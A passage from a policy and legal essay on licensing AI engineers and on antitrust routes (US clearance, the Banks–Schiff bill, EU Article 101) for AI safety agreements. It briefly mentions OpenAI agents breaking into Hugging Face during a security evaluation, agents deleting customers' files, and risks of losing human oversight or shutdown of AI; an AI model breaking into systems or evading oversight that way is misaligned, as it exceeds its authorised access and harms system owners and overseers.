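The board and the professional associations would write both technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on one edition, reviewing the research, testing draft criteria in practice and inviting public criticism. Sharma finds the existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison.

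Sharma argues that American judges will not hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care until the law licenses them and makes their standards compulsory. Suppose those standards required engineers to test a diagnostic tool on patients from each hospital that will use it. If the tool then missed a tumour, an engineer who had skipped the test could be liable for malpractice, while one who had run it properly would have a good defence, however serious the harm. Compulsory records of design decisions would help the patient find out what had gone wrong.

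*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier version of the plan, predicts that employers would pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. An employer would then have its own reasons not to overrule an engineer who insisted on a test. This might work well for diagnostic tools, but it would do much less to prevent catastrophes. Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and an AI engineer's insurer is unlikely to offer more. For the largest risks, the threat of losing a licence would probably have to be the main deterrent.

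Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which could censure or fine the engineer, require extra training or revoke the licence. Sharma acknowledges that medical boards lack the money and staff to enforce their standards properly, and that doctors have used them to keep competitors out. Under the plan, the federal board would therefore have ample funding, publish more about its disciplinary work and have as many members from outside the profession as from within it. Another agency, such as the FTC, could take over enforcement. A state board with the same equal split might not meet the staff guidance, because engineers with half the votes could block any decision that needed a majority.

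### Objections to a licence

The term "AI engineer" has no settled definition. A developer's staff may include people who clean data, write ordinary software, design experiments and maintain computers, and all of them affect the finished model. Sharma would let the board define the work, because Congress could not keep a definition up to date. But the North Carolina dentists abused this kind of discretion when they treated teeth whitening as dentistry. If engineers on the board could decide that fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for a new use) required a licence, they could put thousands of small firms out of business. The supervisor should therefore have to approve every extension of the definition.

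Licences can also reduce the number of practitioners and raise prices. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some requirements are hard to defend. On average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma replies that critics generalise from bad examples, and that the harshest still accept licences for some services whose quality consumers cannot judge. An individual licence might even help competition, because engineers could use it to win investors' trust when they left a large company to start their own.

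The cost of a licence depends on what the board requires. Thomas puts the pay of a first-rate AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, a week spent preparing for an exam costs about $19,000 in working time, while a compulsory one-year course costs $1 million. A firm with ten such engineers could afford the exam preparation, at about $190,000 in total, but might not survive the cost of the course. The board could exempt experienced engineers from the course, but then newcomers would bear the cost and the engineers who wrote the rule would avoid it.

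The exemption for research and open-source work spares hobbyists and students from seeking permission, but it leaves a large gap because a model can do harm without being sold. An engineer who ran a security evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face might be exempt as a researcher. A company could give away a powerful open-weight model and claim to be outside the commercial market. A better exemption might depend on how dangerous the model is, so that a student with a small model needed no licence but a team training a frontier model did, whether or not it planned to sell the model.

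AI methods change quickly, and a licence might certify knowledge that is already out of date. Choi thought the field was too young and lacked the agreed standards that a professional standard of care requires. Sharma thinks these are reasons to create a profession, because a profession would push its members to agree. Practitioners also notice new methods sooner than legislators do, and doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. These are good arguments for letting experts write the standards, but they do not show that experts can do so fast enough. The psychiatrists' six years would be far too long for AI. FINRA's procedure for minor changes is much faster, but a state board could not safely copy it for rules that restrict competition, because immunity requires the supervisor to act before the rule takes effect.

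A developer might avoid a licensing law by moving the work abroad. Sharma wants a federal licence because AI crosses state borders, but it crosses national borders just as easily. A law could instead require a licensed engineer to approve any model that a company offers in the United States, wherever it was trained. Thomas proposes similar rules for companies. Cloud providers could not offer a foreign model until someone had certified it, and a business that deployed an open-weight model would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas concedes that determined individuals would still get access to foreign models. Rules for models offered in the United States also would not prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory.

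### The software engineering licence

The United States has already tried to license software engineers, with little success. In 1998 the Texas engineering board became the first in the country to recognise software engineering as a separate branch for licensing. No exam in the subject existed yet, so the first applicants qualified through long experience and references.

In 1999 the council of the ACM, a computing society, decided that licensing software engineers was premature and would do little to make software more reliable. The next year the ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE's computer society to develop software engineering as a profession, because the project had become too closely tied to licensing. The ACM worried that a licence would give the public false assurance, since nobody knew which practices would reliably produce safe software. AI engineers could raise the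 same objection today about the most capable models, though they have much better evidence about some narrower faults.

Supporters of licensing persisted, and in 2013 the national council that prepares engineering exams introduced one for software engineers. In 2018 the council announced that it would drop the exam, which only 81 people had taken over five sittings. It held the final exam in April 2019. Most software engineers had no reason to take it, since employers did not ask for the licence and the industrial exemption covered many engineers. An AI licence would probably fail in the same way unless the law reserved some important task for licence holders.

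In Canada the argument has largely been about the title. Provincial laws reserve the word "engineer" for licensed professionals, and regulators have objected when technology companies call their programmers software engineers. Alberta's regulator asked a court to stop one such company, Jobber, from using the title. The court refused in November 2023, having found no evidence that the practice harmed the public. The provincial government then changed the law to let people call themselves software engineers without a licence.

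A law that restricts who can use the title "AI engineer" is easier to write than one that restricts who can do the work, and it restricts competition less. But it would do little for AI safety, because a company could rename its AI engineers "model developers" and have them keep doing the same work.

### Licences for safety officers and auditors

Recent proposals would license fewer people. In the July 2026 essay, Thomas suggests that each frontier developer appoint safety officers, and that those who sign off on required evaluations might need a licence from the federally supervised body. The officers would form a committee across companies with direct access to the body's board, and could keep any licence if they changed employers. This would avoid much of the difficulty of defining an AI engineer, because the law would only have to identify the evaluations that need a signature. It would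 also reserve a specific task for licence holders, which the software licence generally failed to do.

A small group of officers would be easier to train and supervise than a whole profession, but each would be under more pressure. A developer waiting to release a model might replace an officer who refused to sign. The body could require the developer to report every refusal, and could bar a second officer from signing until someone outside the company had examined the first officer's reasons.

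Other plans would license the organisations that check AI models. As Thomas described it in April 2026, California's pending bill SB 813 would set up a government commission to license "independent verification organizations". Verification would be voluntary, and AI companies that chose it would gain some protection from liability. The Cato Institute essay suggests that accredited evaluators could test frontier models before release, under separate private bodies for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A federal agency would supervise each body and have the final say on blocking a model.

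Thomas criticises the Californian bill for giving AI companies no direct part in writing the standards, although they know the most about their models. Under the North Carolina decision, however, this would be an advantage, because a commission not controlled by people active in the industry might not need active supervision to claim immunity. Developers could still give the commission evidence and comment on its drafts.

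## Exemptions and advance clearance from antitrust agencies

State-action immunity requires a legislature to act, and engineers may want to adopt a safety canon before then. They can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on the draft canon, notify both agencies of a joint research project, or follow any published guidelines. Congress could also exempt some safety agreements from antitrust law.

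| Route | Who can use it | What it protects | Private and state suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | Anyone planning new conduct | The department states whether it currently intends to sue | Still possible |
| FTC advisory opinion | Anyone planning new conduct | The FTC will not act against applicants who rely on the opinion in good faith, unless it first withdraws the opinion | Still possible |
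| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Parties to a joint research or production project, and standards organisations | Rule-of-reason review, with damages limited to actual losses | Still possible, but without triple damages |
| Agency guidelines | Everyone, without applying | Nothing directly, though they show how the agencies will analyse an agreement | Still possible |
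| Exemption by Congress | Whomever the law covers | The conduct the law describes | Barred as far as the law provides |

### Asking an agency first

Under the Justice Department's regulations, anyone may request a business review letter, but only about conduct that has not yet begun. The department may decline to answer. A favourable letter covers only those who joined in the request, and the department remains free to sue later. According to the regulations, however, it has never brought criminal charges over a plan it had cleared after full and truthful disclosure. That would reassure engineers, who could risk prison without clearance.

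A letter can lose much of its value when the department's leaders change. In a 2015 letter, the department told the IEEE that it did not intend to challenge the group's new patent policy. In 2020, under a different administration, it said in a supplement that parts of the letter were out of date and denied having endorsed the policy.

The FTC gives formal advisory opinions on requests that raise a new legal question or a matter of significant public interest, and a safety canon would probably qualify on both grounds. The FTC can withdraw an opinion, but its rules protect applicants who disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stop the conduct promptly once they learn of the withdrawal. In 1983 the FTC gave a broadly favourable opinion on an ethics code proposed by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the eye surgeons' body that later won the *Schachar* case.

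A society of salaried engineers might still do better to approach the Justice Department than the FTC. The FTC's authority over non-profit bodies is limited, and a society that hoped to rely on that limit would weaken its position by asking the FTC for clearance. Neither agency's opinion binds the other, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic* from suing.

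Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that both procedures often take months. That is too slow for researchers who discover a danger in one company's model and need to warn another company the same week. A professional body drafting a code that should last for years can more easily wait. It would have trouble later, because a letter covers only the conduct described in the request and tests for AI models go out of date quickly. The body could put the duty to test in the canon and the current tests in an annex, then ask the department to review the procedure for changing the annex.

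### Notification under the 1993 Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. Joint projects get the same two protections as standards organisations. Courts judge the projects under the rule of reason, and parties that notify both agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement do not have to pay triple damages, even under state law. Defendants can also recover legal fees in some cases.

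Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Engineers from several companies could therefore notify the agencies of a project to develop a test for dangerous hacking abilities.

A canon that forbids members to build models that fail the test would fall outside the Act. Felstead notes that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as well as most limits on the parties' research outside the project. The professional body would do better to notify the agencies of the research that produces the test and separately ask them for a letter about the canon that relies on it.

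*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* also objects that notification usually requires a formal contract, which is often unsuitable when researchers need to cooperate quickly. This requirement matters less to a professional body, which already works through written rules and could sign a research contract with a university or a testing laboratory.

Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and would apply only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

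### The withdrawn guidelines and the 2026 inquiry

For more than 20 years, companies could consult the two agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. One zone covered projects whose participants together had no more than 20% of any affected market. That zone could not have covered an agreement among all the leading AI developers, and no zone covered conduct that was illegal per se. The guidelines would have helped AI engineers understand the agencies' reasoning more than they would have protected them from lawsuits.

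The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to Felstead, they said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead took this as a sign that the FTC might be willing to write new guidance.

By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists several submissions that asked for guidance on cooperation over AI security:

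- Two came from organisations that work on security, RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks.
- Three came from groups or scholars who usually favour free markets: the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center.
- One came from the Law Reform Institute, through which the article's authors had already developed a proposal for legislation.

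The support is broad, but none of these submissions came from a professional body of engineers. Guidance limited to when companies may warn one another about an attack would leave most of such a body's questions unanswered. The body would need to know whether its members may agree to follow a testing standard as well as write one, whether several employers may require the same certificate, and whether it may withdraw that certificate from an engineer who approved an untested model. No replacement guidelines had been widely reported by early December 2026.

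Even good guidelines would leave companies with some legal risk. In April 2014 the two agencies said antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Companies remained uncertain, partly because the agencies could not stop private or state-law claims, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. Federal officials have also been more guarded about AI. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported in April that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but warned companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration.

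### The Banks and Schiff bill

A federal bill would go much further than guidelines. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. The sponsors were especially worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

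The text covers much more than espionage. It would exempt two kinds of conduct: sharing information or assistance about a listed risk, and agreeing to delay or limit AI in order to reduce one. The second kind includes limits on training and development as well as on release. The listed risks are:

1. theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security;
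2. substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
3. serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
4. a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system;
5. AI that improves itself, or helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above; and
6. vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

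The bill does not mention professional bodies, but it could cover one. It protects agreements between "non-Federal entities" as defined in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a definition that includes individuals, non-profit organisations and their employees. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), is narrower and gives examples of agreements made through government centres, the Frontier Model Forum "or other industrial consortia". A court would normally follow the enacted text, so engineers who adopted a canon against building models that help terrorists make weapons would have a good argument that the exemption applied to them.

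Before any coordinated delay or limit under the canon, the participants would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need permission. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the conduct served any other purpose. A canon meant partly to create work for members, or to raise the profession's standing, could fail this test. The participants would then face an ordinary antitrust suit, including triple damages.

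Discipline is harder to fit into the exemption. Expelling a member who helped to release a forbidden model might be exempt as part of an agreement to limit releases. Refusing to deal with any engineer at a company that had not joined would look much more like a boycott. The bill's protection for sharing information does not permit boycotts, price-fixing or market division. The bill does not state the same limits for agreements to delay or limit AI, perhaps because any such agreement could look like a boycott. A professional body would be unwise to treat this omission as permission to punish outsiders.

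Even if the participants had proved an honest purpose, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. Suppose American engineers stopped work on a model that could find security flaws, while a Chinese developer kept building one. The Attorney General could argue that the delay left American hospitals and power companies without a defence they needed. The engineers would have to show that a careful release would be worse than the delay.

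The exemption would be most useful for a canon that protects outsiders, because the bill would accept that purpose if the danger is on the list. It would not help with a canon on chatbots that give harmful eating advice or agents that delete customers' files, because neither is normally a listed risk. Engineers would have to defend such a canon on the ordinary ground that it helps buyers.

The bill handles notices less well. The department could use a notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and would have to withhold it from the public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a notice might describe an attack that nobody can yet prevent, but customers might not know that an agreement had delayed the product they wanted. Felstead's proposed amendment would be safer in this respect because it calls for a transparent process and a time limit. The bill requires neither, but a professional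 body could publish a version of its notice without the dangerous details and set its own end date.

Google, several AI safety groups and two technology trade associations endorsed the bill. Senators had also secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By early December, neither measure had been widely reported as enacted.

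### The request for a wider exemption

According to Law360, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This goes further than the "narrow waiver" for safety conversations that Amodei's September essay called for. Regulators could grant only part of the request, because the Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away a customer's right to sue.

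Three days after the essay appeared, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The administration expressed the same suspicion in its "moat-digging" remark.

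It is reasonable to be suspicious when an antitrust exemption is combined with a barrier to entry, because incumbents can profit from a slowdown only if newcomers cannot overtake them. But a genuine safety agreement needs the same protection, since a pause by three developers fails if a fourth builds the dangerous model. The combination therefore does not reveal the companies' motive, but it does make it necessary that someone else decide how high the barrier is and how long the pause lasts.

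A professional body of engineers could ask for less protection than the companies, because it has no need to keep new developers out of the market. It could seek protection only for a test that any developer may pass. Its request would be easier to distinguish from the companies' if the body published its canon, had independent funding and did not ask for new rules on who may build AI.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

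Felstead favours narrow protection, because even a company that expects to win in court must consider years of litigation, class actions and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. But he opposes a "general dispensation" for AI companies and wants conditions that would prevent them from using safety as a cover for collusion.

There is some direct evidence that uncertainty deters cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. But Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help a competitor can use antitrust concerns as an excuse, so an exemption might produce less cooperation than its supporters expect.

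In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies already have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The argument is more convincing for joint testing and standards than for a pause, which these routes protect poorly.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most wanted no exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One recommended "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters and advisory opinions, while warning that industries had often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that Congress would write a single rule unsuited to different situations, but also wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A third preferred guidance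 because agencies can amend or withdraw it as technology changes. Minority views ranged from regulating AI in advance to requiring an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for joint research, information sharing and most standards. Guidance is flexible, but that also means companies cannot count on it to last, as they learned when the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines. It also cannot stop a private plaintiff from using the engineers' precedent against a canon that protects only outsiders, so engineers who want to adopt such a canon need legislation.

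Hanley and Rao oppose the companies' exemption altogether and would structure AI safety talks without one until the federal government has better leadership. Their accusation that the request is "a ruse" is hard to test, because a company can sincerely fear a disaster and also want weaker competition. Their position is strongest against a broad exemption that would let the companies choose what to delay. It is weaker against a law that lists the risks, makes the participants prove their purpose and lets the government stop them.

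### What a professional body should send

A professional body would have the best chance of clearance if it asked about a specific draft and supplied the evidence that earlier professions lacked. Its request to the Justice Department should contain:

1. **The complete rules.** These include the canon, the tests, the disciplinary procedure and any advice on interpretation. Such advice can make a voluntary rule binding, as it did for the Virginia lawyers.
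2. **The people behind them.** The body should disclose its funders, its members' employers and the drafters' shareholdings. It should also say whether any company plans to require membership. Such a company should join the request, because otherwise the letter would not cover it.
3. **Evidence about buyers.** The request should identify the faults that customers miss and show, with the kind of studies that the American Medical Association lacked, how the canon would help.
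4. **The cost to competition.** The body should estimate what compliance would cost a small developer and an open-weight developer, and list any current products that would fail the tests.
5. **The alternatives.** If warnings or voluntary certificates did not solve the problem, the request should include the results. If nobody has tried them, the body should try them before it proposes a ban.
6. **Limits on the exchange of information.** The request should explain how the body will keep commercial secrets out of members' hazard reports.
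7. **A date for review.** The request should explain who can change the tests, how developers can appeal and when the canon will expire unless members renew it.

The body should ask about each duty separately, so that doubts about a duty to refuse to build do not prevent the department from clearing a duty to disclose hazards or test models. The department normally publishes the request and its reply, and a plaintiff would quote an unfavourable reply. An applicant can withdraw a request before publication, and should consider doing so if the department's questions reveal a serious problem.

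Under current law, a request should not centre on evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, because that evidence does not show how the canon helps competition. If Congress passed the Banks and Schiff bill, a separate notice should centre on the same evidence and on why a delay would reduce the danger rather than let a less careful developer create it.

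## Professional rules under European, British and Australian competition law

US clearance would not protect a safety canon abroad. According to *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a legal analysis of cooperation between AI developers, EU competition law can reach any foreign company with customers in the EU, and a breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The EU also cannot grant the kind of waiver that Amodei wants from the US government, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. They can ask the European Commission, the EU's main competition authority, for informal guidance on a new question, but its answer does not bind the courts.

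On the other hand, European judges are more willing than American ones to let a profession restrict competition for the public's sake.

### Article 101 and salaried engineers

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between "undertakings", decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices, if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a formal agreement. Hua and Belfield note that Article 101 can cover even a gentlemen's agreement, and that companies can break the law even if they never carry out what they agreed. Calling a canon advisory would therefore not be enough to take it outside Article 101.

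An undertaking is anyone who offers goods or services on a market. In *Wouters v Algemene Raad van de Nederlandse Orde van Advocaten* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dutch lawyers were undertakings because they charged fees and bore their own losses. It also held that their bar was an association of undertakings, even though a statute had created it and given it power to make rules.

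A salaried engineer bears no such risk. In *Becu* (1999), the same court held that dock workers were not undertakings, because employees are part of the business that employs them. A professional body whose members are all employees might therefore fall outside Article 101, whereas in the United States a plaintiff could call its members' refusal to work a group boycott. The argument for this exemption is weaker if some members are self-employed consultants or run their own companies. If developers adopted the canon themselves, Article 101 would apply to them as it does to any competitors.

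*Wouters* also describes a European counterpart to state-action immunity. If a member state defines the public-interest criteria that a profession's rules must meet, and keeps the final decision for itself, the rules remain state measures and the competition rules for undertakings do not cover them. The Dutch bar's rules did not qualify, because lawyers elected its governing bodies and the statute required only that its rules serve the "proper practice of the profession".

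### Restrictions by object and by effect

Some agreements are so likely to harm competition that nobody has to prove their effects. Lawyers call these "restrictions by object", and they are roughly equivalent to per se offences in American law. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union gives price-fixing, limits on production capacity and the division of customers as the main examples. To classify an agreement, a court examines its content, its economic and legal context, and its aims. If the agreement does not restrict competition by object, the court then examines its effects.

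*Tondela* concerned Portuguese football clubs that agreed, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, not to hire players who ended their contracts because of it. The agreement restricted competition for players, but it may also have protected competition on the pitch, since a league is hardly fair if rich clubs can buy their rivals' players in mid-season. The Court of Justice told the Portuguese court to take that aim into account. It said that aims that are legitimate but "neutral from a competition standpoint" do not help to defend an agreement in the same way.

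Public safety seems to be an aim that neither promotes nor restricts competition. To keep a canon from being classed as a restriction of competition "by object", engineers would therefore do better to argue, as in the United States, that the canon helps buyers who cannot judge safety.

A duty to test models before release would probably not restrict competition by object, because any developer could run the tests and then sell its model. The duty should set only a minimum. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. A canon that required engineers to run the agreed tests and no others would be open to the same objection.

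A ban on building is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a rule against all work above a capability level would do most of these things. A ban limited to models that fail a safety test is more likely to survive a challenge, since the developer can repair the model and release it.

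Hiring rules carry a separate risk under competition law. The Court of Justice held that the football clubs' hiring agreement must count as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context shows otherwise. Developers that refused to hire engineers from a company that ignored the canon would have to overcome the same presumption, and they could not cite a football league's need for stable teams.

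### Lawyers, swimmers and accountants

A profession can defend a rule on public-interest grounds if the rule restricts competition only by its effects. This defence comes from *Wouters*, a case about two members of the Amsterdam bar who wanted to practise in partnership with firms linked to the accountants Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse. The bar's rules forbade such partnerships.

The Court of Justice accepted that the ban restricted competition. Business clients often need legal and accounting advice together, and a joint firm could have offered both, perhaps more cheaply. But Dutch lawyers had to act only in their client's interest and keep the client's secrets, while accountants certified company accounts for the benefit of outsiders and had no comparable duty of secrecy. The bar could reasonably conclude that a lawyer in a joint firm might be unable to meet those obligations. The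 ban therefore did not infringe the treaty, even though some other member states allowed such partnerships.

The American engineers' society made a similar argument, that competition would tempt its members to do worse work, and lost. European judges were willing to ask whether the profession's fear was reasonable, and they considered both the interests of clients and "the sound administration of justice".

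In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the court applied the same reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for nandrolone, a banned steroid, challenged the anti-doping rules as a restriction of competition. The judges held that such rules could be unlawful if they set the threshold for a positive test too low or the penalties too high, but that the swimmers had not shown that either was the case. If a professional body suspended an engineer over a failed safety test, the engineer could make the same two complaints, so the body would need a range of penalties and evidence for its pass mark.

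Portugal's professional body for accountants was less successful in *OTOC* (2013). It required members to earn an average of 35 training credits a year, reserved 12 of them for courses that only it could provide, and required other providers to get its approval to compete for the rest. The Court of Justice accepted that compulsory training could protect the quality of accountants' work, but ruled that the scheme was unlawful if it eliminated competition in a substantial part of the training market and discriminated against rivals in the rest. The body could have published clear criteria and accepted any course that met them.

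A testing duty would repeat this mistake if the body that wrote the canon also sold the only approved test.

In *Tondela*, the Court of Justice set out the defence in its current form. Those relying on it must show, with convincing arguments and evidence, that:

1. the rule pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not in itself anticompetitive;
2. the rule is suitable for achieving that objective, and no less restrictive measure would be equally effective; and
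3. its restrictive effects are not disproportionate, in particular by eliminating all competition.

Nothing in this list requires the people who benefit to be customers. A duty to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon could therefore be justified by the safety of people who aren't customers, which is not the case in the United States.

### What changed in December 2023

On 21 December 2023 the Court of Justice decided three sports cases together and held that the *Wouters* defence is not available for restrictions by object. The best known concerned the European Super League, a breakaway football competition. Football's governing bodies had threatened to punish clubs and players that joined it. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, a blog post by a lawyer who had represented the complainants in one of the other cases, argues that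 the new limit was unnecessary because the court could have counted the likely harm to competition against a rule when assessing its proportionality. It also asks whether the court had made the defence "practically obsolete".

The court had also claimed that the limit was implicit in its earlier decisions. In a comment on the post, Steve Weatherill objects that a 2017 ruling on Bulgarian lawyers' minimum fees had applied the defence to decisions with the "object or effect" of restricting competition. In January 2024 the court applied the new limit to the Bulgarian fees.

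The defence has survived, however. According to the blog post, the court might have confined it to rules made by professional and sporting associations, but *Tondela* extended it to any form of coordination between an association and its members. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-428/23* (2026) held that the defence can also cover a federation's rules for its own members that affect outside businesses, in that case football agents. A canon could similarly affect cloud providers or testing laboratories that have not joined the professional body.

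A week later the court considered the rules for agents set by FIFA, football's world governing body. Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations' Governance* (2026) says the rules include a compulsory licence and probity checks. FIFA's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller, report that the licence "can be justified". Football Legal's *RRC Sports* (2026) emphasises that the court found some of the rules incompatible with competition law and left others to national courts. The case therefore gives some support to a private licence for engineers, but a national court would still have to examine the particular scheme.

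How a body applies its rules matters as much as their purpose. *EU competition law and sports* (Ibáñez Colomo, 2024) quotes a passage from the Super League judgment in which the court treated rules on prior approval and sanctions as restrictions by object because no framework made them "transparent, objective, precise, non-discriminatory and proportionate". A professional body that approved models case by case, on unpublished grounds, could lose the public-interest defence before a court had considered whether the models were dangerous.

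The *Wouters* defence should therefore be available for a published testing duty, but probably not for a capability limit. A ban on building models that fail a test falls between the two. If engineers adopted the ban independently and applied it to each model based on that model's results, a court might examine its effects and let them justify it. If the leading developers adopted it together, a court would be more likely to treat it as an agreement to limit production.

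### Article 101(3) and people outside the market

A restriction by object can still be lawful under Article 101(3), which has four conditions. The agreement must:

1. improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress;
2. give consumers a fair share of the benefit;
3. impose only restrictions that are indispensable; and
4. leave competition in a substantial part of the market.

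The parties must prove all four. Hua and Belfield consider this possible in theory but difficult for restrictions by object.

The European Commission's decision in *CECED* (1999) is an encouraging precedent for a ban. Washing machine manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object, but exempted it. Buyers would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission also took into account the benefit to society of less pollution. The manufacturers could still compete on price, design and further energy savings. However, they received an individual exemption, which AI engineers could no longer obtain, and their customers saved money whether or not they cared about pollution.

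The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors explain when benefits to the wider public count. The parties must identify who benefits, show that consumers in the affected market are among them, and show that those consumers' share of the benefit outweighs the harm they suffer. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. But European clothes buyers may get little of the benefit if cotton farming pollutes less on another continent.

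This falls between ignoring outsiders and counting them fully. In the earlier example, a ban on an unsafe AI system cost buyers 50 on each sale and prevented 60 in damage to other people. If half of that damage would instead fall on people who buy such systems, their share of the benefit is 30, less than the 50 they lose, so the ban fails. It would pass only if buyers suffered more than five-sixths of the damage (50 ÷ 60). That may become easier to show as more people use AI, but the engineers would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

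The same guidelines give technical standards a simpler route. A standard will normally fall outside Article 101(1) if:

1. anyone in the affected market can take part in writing it;
2. the procedure is transparent;
3. nobody has to comply with it; and
4. everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A professional body could publish a safety test that meets these conditions. If the body also adopted a canon under which it disciplined members for ignoring the test, the canon would not meet the third condition. The body would have to defend the canon separately, most likely under *Wouters*.

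The guidelines make an exception for sustainability standards, which participants may bind themselves to follow. Outsiders must remain free not to comply, and participants must be free to go further. In addition, either the participating companies must have no more than 20% of the market, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Other conditions cover open procedure, access and the exchange of information. Constantin treats this safe harbour as irrelevant to AI because it covers only sustainability. However, the guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so engineers could argue that a test for attacks on power grids qualifies. Relying on that argument would be risky because the guidelines were not written with AI safety in mind.

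European enforcers may also be unsympathetic. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September 2026 that the EU's top antitrust official saw competition as a safeguard. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reported that Mistral and other European companies accused their US rivals that month of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. A canon written mainly by employees of American developers would face opposition from the start, so European engineers would need a real part in drafting it.

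### Britain's lost exclusion

Britain's Competition Act 1998 originally allowed the government to designate a profession's rules and so exclude them from the ban on anticompetitive agreements, the kind of protection that AI engineers might want. The eligible services included engineering. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, recommended abolishing the exclusion, and Parliament did so with effect from 2003.

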